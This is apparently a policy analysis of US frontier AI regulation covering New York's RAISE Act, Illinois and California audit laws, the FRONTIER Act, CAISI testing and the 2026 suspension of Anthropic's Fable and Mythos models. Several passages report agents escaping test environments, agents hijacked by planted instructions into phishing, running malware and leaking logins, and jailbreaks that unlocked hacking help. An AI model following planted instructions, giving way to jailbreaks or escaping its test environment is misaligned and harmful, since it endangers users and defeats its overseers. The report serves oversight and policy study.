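The rules on disclosing owners depend on whether the company is publicly traded. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50 percent, and many such companies have no owner that large. New York could learn much less about who owned a private developer if it listed its shares on a stock exchange.

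The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or any of the reported information changes materially.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement differs from a licence because the act does not tell DIGIT to judge whether a model is safe before accepting a statement. After a hearing, a company that files nothing or fails to correct false information can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year this comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register.

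The Attorney General might also seek the larger penalties of up to $3 million, because they apply to companies that fail to transmit a required document. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Registered companies also pay the cost of running the scheme, in shares that the department sets. If the scheme cost $10.4 million a year and ten companies paid equal shares, each would owe about $1 million. If a company fails to register, DIGIT can recover its unpaid share on top of the daily penalty. These payments give the register steadier funding than a register that depends entirely on the state budget would have.

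### A list of companies

DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements, without the names of their contacts. The list does not identify their models, so a company with one frontier model would have the same kind of entry as a company with twenty. Developers would not have to report training compute or test results in their statements.

The register is still useful in an emergency, because officials would know whom to call and have two other people to try if nobody answered. But it would not help them tell whether two incident reports concerned the same model.

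DIGIT could build a partial list of models from the transparency reports on companies' websites, which cover released models. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use might reveal others, but the act does not require companies to list each unreleased model separately.

The register also omits any developer with revenue of $500 million or less, even if its model is as capable as larger companies' models. Such a developer still has to report critical safety incidents, so DIGIT could first learn of the developer from an incident report.

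DIGIT may be able to fix some of these problems itself. The act lets it decide what information a disclosure statement must contain and consider new reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. So it probably wouldn't have to wait for the legislature before asking registered companies to list their frontier models. Adding smaller developers to the register would be harder, since the act requires only large ones to register.

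### Faster reports and higher penalties

The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If its engineers found convincing evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday, the report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if they were still investigating. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from when a developer "discovers" an incident but does not define that term, so a company might try to delay the start by waiting for its investigation to finish.

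Early reports often contain mistakes, but both states let developers send corrections. New York has the better rule for an incident that could spread, because officials may need to warn other companies while an attack is still going on. Faster reporting does not help with incidents outside the definition, though, and New York copied California's definition, including its gap for cyber incidents in which nobody is hurt.

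An imminent risk of death or serious injury requires a report within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority. Infobae, citing DIGIT's official page, says this report does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that the department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines. DIGIT may share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, but the public cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests.

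The Attorney General, who set up an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company failed to send four quarterly summaries and a court treated each failure as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 million. For one of the biggest developers, the penalty for a first violation would be very small compared with the European fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, and the damage to its reputation might matter more. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

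Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is considering additions to the act, including emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down a model that is out of control.

### The evaluation centre at Binghamton

DIGIT will have help from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the centre in January 2026 and launched it on the day the portal opened. Donors gave $30 million in initial funding and the university system provided $25 million, according to her office's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*.

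The centre will bring together about 80 researchers. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU.* (2026) names its interim directors as Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who leads research at Columbia University. The centre will use the computers of Empire AI, a consortium of universities with about $340 million from the state and $160 million from private investors.

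The centre's researchers will test whether people can manipulate AI systems, obtain dangerous results from them or use them to compromise privacy. Morrisett told CBS News, in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, that the centre could also work on preventing agents from escaping their test environments. One possible approach is formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to check that software behaves as specified. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

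The centre's main weakness is its limited access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act will not change this for unreleased models. The act does not require a company to give the centre an account, let alone its weights or source code, which the European Commission can demand.

The researchers can still do useful work on released models. They can prompt a hosted model as a customer would, and they can run an open-weight model on Empire AI's computers and remove its safeguards. They can also compare their findings with a company's public claims. To study a model that a company uses only internally, they would need the company's cooperation.

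Their independence from the large developers is an advantage, since neither the gift nor the state's funding depends on a good result. But the RAISE Act exempts Empire AI, so if the consortium trained a frontier model, it would not have to give the state the reports required of companies.

### The dispute over federal preemption

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the order, he warned of "50 discordant" state standards. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act eight days later.

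A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. His agencies can ask a court to strike one down, but they need grounds in the Constitution or in federal law, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too. Random Lengths News also notes that no federal law requires companies to report dangerous AI incidents.

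The argument for one national standard is strongest where state laws differ. From January 2027, a company will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, and Illinois will add independent audits. If many more states set their own definitions and deadlines, companies could spend a lot of effort on reports that contain little new information for officials.

So far, though, the differences are manageable. The thresholds and main documents are nearly the same in all three states, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". Newsom's new proposals could weaken this argument, because a company would find it much harder to comply with different safety standards and shutdown rules in each state than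 with different reporting deadlines.

The state laws already allow for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both California and New York can also accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still require a copy.

In Congress, the dispute centres on the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would also require audits. The bill originally contained a clause to preempt state laws, but a proposal of November 2026 would make it a federal floor, a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If Congress instead barred states from regulating frontier models, New York could lose both its deadline and its register, even if the federal law created no register to replace it.

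A floor would let states keep trying out stricter rules, which Congress could later copy or avoid, but it would also leave companies to deal with whichever state was strictest. The politics may now favour the states. ABC Color expects the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections to bring closer scrutiny of AI development, but Trump still favours rapid development and could veto a bill he considered too burdensome.

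## Private auditors in Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act

California and New York can penalise large developers that break their published safety plans, but neither state sends anyone into the companies to check. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors. In September 2026 California passed two laws that set standards for such auditors, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the federal government license some of them.

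In the fullest version of this design, officials supervise a few assessors, and the assessors examine the developers. The government needs staff who can judge an assessor's methods and independence, but not its own specialists for every new model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The main risk is that officials come to rely on private firms that are paid by the companies they judge.

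### Auditing a safety plan and testing a model

A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it promised or what the law required. Suppose a developer's safety framework says that biologists will test every model before release and that agents under test will run only on computers cut off from the internet. An auditor would read the test records, interview the managers who approved each release and check the network settings. If the company had skipped the biology test for one model, the auditor would report it.

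These audits do not show whether a model is dangerous, because that requires a capability test. A company could pass its audit with a dangerous model if its framework set a lax limit and the company stayed within it. It could also fail with a harmless model because it missed a deadline.

An assessor can also judge whether a framework is adequate, meaning that following it would reduce the risk enough. That judgement depends on what the models can do, so the assessor would need reliable test results or have to run tests. Illinois requires only a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act would also require one, and would add a judgement of adequacy for the largest developers.

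### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, which suggests that they expect to pass the audits without changing much, though they may also want rules that bind their competitors.

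As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines large parts of the California and New York laws. It uses their definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as New York does, and protects whistleblowers much as California does. From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The statement requires almost the same information as New York's, but companies must renew it every year instead of every two. It lists companies but not their models.

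A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. That section covers the company's safety framework and its duty to follow it, the transparency reports for new models, the summaries of internal risk that companies send to the state, and the honesty of their statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor would check whether the company followed its own plan for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported each one to the state on time.

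Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of documents that the company published with redactions. This gives them more access than California or New York expressly gives its own officials. The company may make them read the documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder for an auditor to prove later what a document contained.

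The act does not expressly let auditors use the models. An auditor who doubted a reported test result could argue that access to the model was reasonably necessary to check it, and the company could answer that "materials" means documents.

The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still apply the permitted redactions. Because Illinois relies on private auditors, the state sees less of the evidence than they do, and it may be unable to read about a serious weakness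 that an auditor knows about.

Under the act's independence rules, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest. Owning shares would clearly count, but a company could argue that a separate consulting contract does not. The act also doesn't stop an auditor from hiring the company's former safety staff to review work they did there, or limit how many years an auditor may serve the same company.

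An auditor cannot order a company to change anything. But a company that fails to follow its framework is violating the law, so an unfavourable report could give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a lawsuit. The maximum penalties match New York's and also apply to a company that skips the audit. A company that skipped two annual audits could owe up to $4 million, less than 1 percent of one year's revenue for any company the law covers. However, customers and journalists would easily see that its reports were missing.

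### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, not of AI models, and neither law requires an AI developer to have an audit.

The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A researcher who measures how well a chatbot writes malicious software, without checking a company's legal compliance, would probably not need to register.

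An auditor's entry lists the auditor's contact details and certifications, the California laws it works under and a description of its procedures. The public can look up auditors and report misconduct. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. The act does not require the agency to test auditors' competence before registering them.

California's independence rules are considerably more detailed than those in Illinois:

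- Auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the client.
- People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the client while it continues.
- An auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The audit team must together have the specialist knowledge that the work requires.

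Someone who finishes an audit could still join the client the next day, provided they had not discussed the job with the client beforehand. Licensed accountants must register, but they satisfy these rules by following their own profession's standards. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board, which has long experience judging independence but little experience with AI.

AB 1405 requires the audit report to list the audit's limitations, including any systems or evidence the auditor could not see. This would help readers tell an audit that found no problems from one that had too little access to find them. But the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

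SB 813 creates a more selective status. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028 it must write the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result.

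Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813, which he wrote, a voluntary and flexible framework. As CIO Dive points out, companies could already hire independent testers. The law gives them an official way to identify competent ones and a possible advantage in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer might therefore pay for an audit to help show that it was careful.

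The two laws set up a market for auditors but create little demand for them. Demand will come first from Illinois, where audits begin a year before California must open its register. An auditor hired for Illinois may also have to register in California if it checks compliance with California's law during the same visit. Such combined checks seem likely because the two states require nearly identical frameworks.

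### The federal versions

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It builds on the Illinois audit, and IAPP says an earlier draft would have dramatically expanded that audit. Anthropic has also given members of Congress a private draft of its own bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

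| Scheme | Companies covered | What the assessor examines | Frequency | Government control over assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the act and the company's own framework | Yearly | No register or licence |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Compliance with the company's own framework | Yearly | No licence |
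| FRONTIER Act, verification | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | Licence from the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | The developer and its models | Regularly | Registration with the Commerce Department |

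The FRONTIER Act's thresholds include spending, so its compliance audit would cover a start-up that had spent billions of dollars from investors but earned only $60 million. The Illinois audit would not cover that company, and neither audit would cover a laboratory with almost no revenue.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give compliance auditors access to personnel and systems as well as documents, so they could more easily argue that they are allowed to use a model. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass an audit by promising very little.

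The verification duty is much more ambitious. An organisation seeking a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every part of that plan adequate. Once licensed, the verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough that each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It would also consider models that the developer used only internally.

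That standard is difficult to apply. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, compared with $10 million if the chance were 1 in 100,000. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much, because nobody has observed enough of these disasters to estimate their frequency. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to choose the more optimistic verifier.

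The bill limits this discretion partly by requiring the verifier to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get the conclusions softened before officials saw them. If both received it on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the verifier how it would respond. The verifier would have seven more days to say whether that response was adequate, and the developer would report to the Under Secretary by 31 March. Officials could also read the full report and supporting evidence on request, which Illinois officials cannot do.

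Between scheduled reports, a verifier would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, for instance because a model had gained new abilities. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. Under the bill, such incidents include any loss of control over a frontier model, even when nobody is hurt, so an agent's escape from a test environment could lead to a new assessment.

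Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would register with the Commerce Department instead of obtaining a licence. Registration would probably let more evaluators start work quickly but give officials less control over their quality. Baker Botts describes the text as an early draft that competes with several other proposals.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. A company that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

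Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to accept embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company could watch training and internal use as they happened, while an annual auditor might find a badly isolated test environment only months after an agent had escaped from it. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day can come to adopt the staff's assumptions. They would need a secure contract and a right to speak to officials, and an informal promise doesn't guarantee either.

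### Who pays and who chooses

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the most direct form of influence, but an auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to please its client. This problem could be worse in AI than in accounting, because so few companies train frontier models. A specialist auditor with three equally valuable clients would lose a third of its revenue if one left.

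Financial auditing shows where this can lead. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to register and inspect the auditors of public companies. The act also barred those auditors from selling their clients many other services, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

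Legislators have copied these reforms unevenly for AI. California will register auditors and forbid them to review their own work. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and require them to disclose their funding. Illinois is the only one of the three that already requires audits, but it neither registers auditors nor expressly bans them from consulting. All three let a company's executives choose its auditor.

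An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this choice matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared two groups of factories. One group chose and paid its own auditors, as was usual. The other group was assigned auditors at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new system they reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

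The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Pollution is also easier to measure again than the quality of a safety plan. Still, the experiment supports paying AI auditors from a common fund. Illinois already has part of what this requires, since it divides the cost of administering its law among large developers. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the experiment's repeated measurements, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to validate earlier findings.

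The sponsors of these laws have answers to the conflict of interest. McNerney's office says SB 813 will ensure that verifiers have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier that lost its licence would lose all its clients, and that threat could outweigh its wish to keep one of them. But the threat works only if officials notice the failure, which may not happen until after an accident.

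### Whether enough auditors exist

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (2026), Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. Accounting standards cover how to collect evidence and stay independent, but not how to decide whether a company has properly tested a model for hacking ability.

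The law also sets a fairly low bar for expertise. An auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet that part by hiring a few specialists. It would probably be good at checking whether managers signed the required approvals, but would depend heavily on the specialists to judge the quality of the tests behind those approvals.

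The number of audits should be small at first, because few companies both train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, also says the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and starting the audits, which is enough time to recruit several teams, especially if companies firmly commit to hiring them.

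People with the right experience will still be scarce, and strict independence rules will exclude some of them. The European Commission may face the same problem. California's compromise is reasonable because it keeps people from auditing work they were recently responsible for but doesn't exclude everyone who has worked in the industry.

The FRONTIER Act handles a shortage of auditors better than Illinois does. Its verification duty would begin at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier with capacity to take a client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' number, capacity and independence. But one licensed verifier would be enough to start the one-year wait, and if only one existed, every very large developer would have to use it and officials would find it hard to revoke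 its licence.

### Who is liable for a bad audit

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier carelessly failed to read half of a company's test results and a model then helped someone attack a hospital, the injured patients probably could not sue the verifier. The immunity would not protect the developer.

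There is a good argument for some protection. A verifier might earn a few million dollars for assessing a model that could cause billions in damage, more than a firm of that size could pay. Without protection, insurers might refuse to cover verifiers, and few organisations would apply for a licence. Arthur Andersen's case also shows the risks of severe punishment. The firm stopped auditing public companies after a criminal conviction in 2002, which the Supreme Court later overturned, and only four very large accounting firms remained.

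The bill gives verifiers near-total immunity, which is more than this argument requires. Capping damages at a multiple of the verifier's fee would keep the liability insurable and still punish carelessness. Under the bill, a verifier's main incentive to be thorough is that the Under Secretary can revoke its licence, so the Commerce Department would need enough expert staff to recognise poor work.

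Illinois gives auditors no special immunity and creates no new right to sue them. Its penalties apply to developers, so an auditor that did careless work could be liable only under ordinary law, such as fraud, negligence and contract law. A developer misled by its auditor could probably sue for breach of contract. A member of the public harmed by the model would have a harder case, because the auditor's agreement was with the developer.

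## Testing before release by the United States government

The FRONTIER Act would require private verifiers to hold a federal licence. The federal government also tests models itself, under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026 it used export law to make Anthropic suspend access to two models that customers were already using. Several bills would make government review compulsory.

### CAISI and its agreements

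The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal office for testing commercial AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its main work stayed the same. It tests whether advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.

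OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the office since 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated theirs to fit the new administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware says the agreements now cover every major US frontier developer.

The agreements let officials test models before and after public release and do research with the developers. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released.

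Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can measure the models' abilities directly. The results also show how much damage would follow if someone bypassed the public version's safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or computer systems to write the questions and judge the answers. CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce brings in national security experts from other agencies. A weapons specialist can spot a dangerous answer that a computer scientist would miss. CAISI says the agreements lead to voluntary improvements in companies' products, so developers get some technical help in return for access.

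The arrangement depends on goodwill on both sides. No statute makes CAISI permanent, so a later administration could close it or change its work. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would make it permanent. Its leadership has already been unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. White House officials were reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, even though he had given up his shares in the company to take the post.

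### A published evaluation

CAISI has published some of its results. In September 2025 it reported how three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

One experiment tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent by planting malicious instructions in the material it read while doing an ordinary task for its user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

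In another experiment, testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested ability on software engineering and cyber tasks, and the best American model solved over 20 percent more of them than the best DeepSeek model.

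The large gap in the jailbreak results is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. It is weaker evidence that the American models were safe, since a determined attacker would try more than one technique. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because a ratio of 12 could mean 60 percent against 5 percent or 1.2 percent against 0.1 percent.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run these tests without the company's agreement. The public may not see similar results for unreleased American models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

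### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In early May 2026, the press reported that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had led President Trump to consider requiring review of models before release. The order he signed on 2 June made the review voluntary.

The order's full text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a framework for sharing models. The process has four steps:

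1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with the classified test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides whether the model passes the threshold. The director must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser.
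3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could start testing on 1 September, two months before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered five days would still be within the order's terms.

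Keeping the test classified stops developers from training their models on the questions and attackers from learning from them. But it also means a developer cannot work out for itself whether a model is covered. With a compute threshold, a company can calculate this from its own training plans. With a classified test, it has to ask the government, and it may not learn how close its model came to being covered.

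The threshold also measures only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. CAISI tests for biological risks under its own agreements, so this gap matters most for developers that have not signed one.

The Congressional Research Service identifies other ways the framework could miss dangerous models. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. Companies may hesitate to join because they could face detailed questions about their models' architecture and training data.

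Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers and states that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. A developer therefore could not rely on clause (c) in court if an agency restricted its model on other grounds. The Commerce Department restricted a developer's model on such grounds ten days after Trump signed the order.

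### A framework nobody outside has read

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported an official as saying that they had finished the framework on time and that talks on the next steps had begun. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day.

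Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the framework document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is also unclear which developers have joined. The five companies with CAISI agreements are the obvious candidates, but those agreements are separate and do not commit them to the framework.

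There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it is much harder to justify secrecy about the scheme's rules, such as how long a review takes, who sees a company's confidential information and what happens if the company disagrees with the result. A small developer would want to know these things before joining. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers also cannot find out whether either takes part.

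### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two closely related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. Fable has extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users because of its hacking abilities. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

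Soon after the launch, a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak that reportedly let users get Mythos-level hacking help from Fable. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the company had done so by midnight.

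The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's conduct had destroyed trust.

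In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it. According to the company, the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

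An independent tester could have settled much of this by giving several models the same code and comparing what they found. If GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, the jailbreak added little danger. Neither side has published a comparison that outsiders could check. The government may have had classified evidence that it could not share.

The restrictions ended in stages. A letter of 26 June let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter said talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had restored access on 1 July, a little under three weeks after the shutdown.

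techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes Lutnick's final letter, which Reuters had seen, and what Anthropic agreed to in return. The company would actively look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for these models and future ones. The department could bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

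### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick wrote in his first letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This reason had little to do with jailbreaks as such.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, and the department does not have to consult the public first. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

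The ban's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, but applied the ban to all foreign nationals, so even a nurse in Canada lost access. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic was exporting anything. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but users of a hosted model receive only its answers. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology does not count as releasing it.

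The government could plausibly reply that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use something the rules already cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. This could justify controls on certain answers, but the letter restricted whole models. The government could also reply that foreign rivals could copy a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review counters that people can also reconstruct a finished program's source code with enough effort, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude finished programs.

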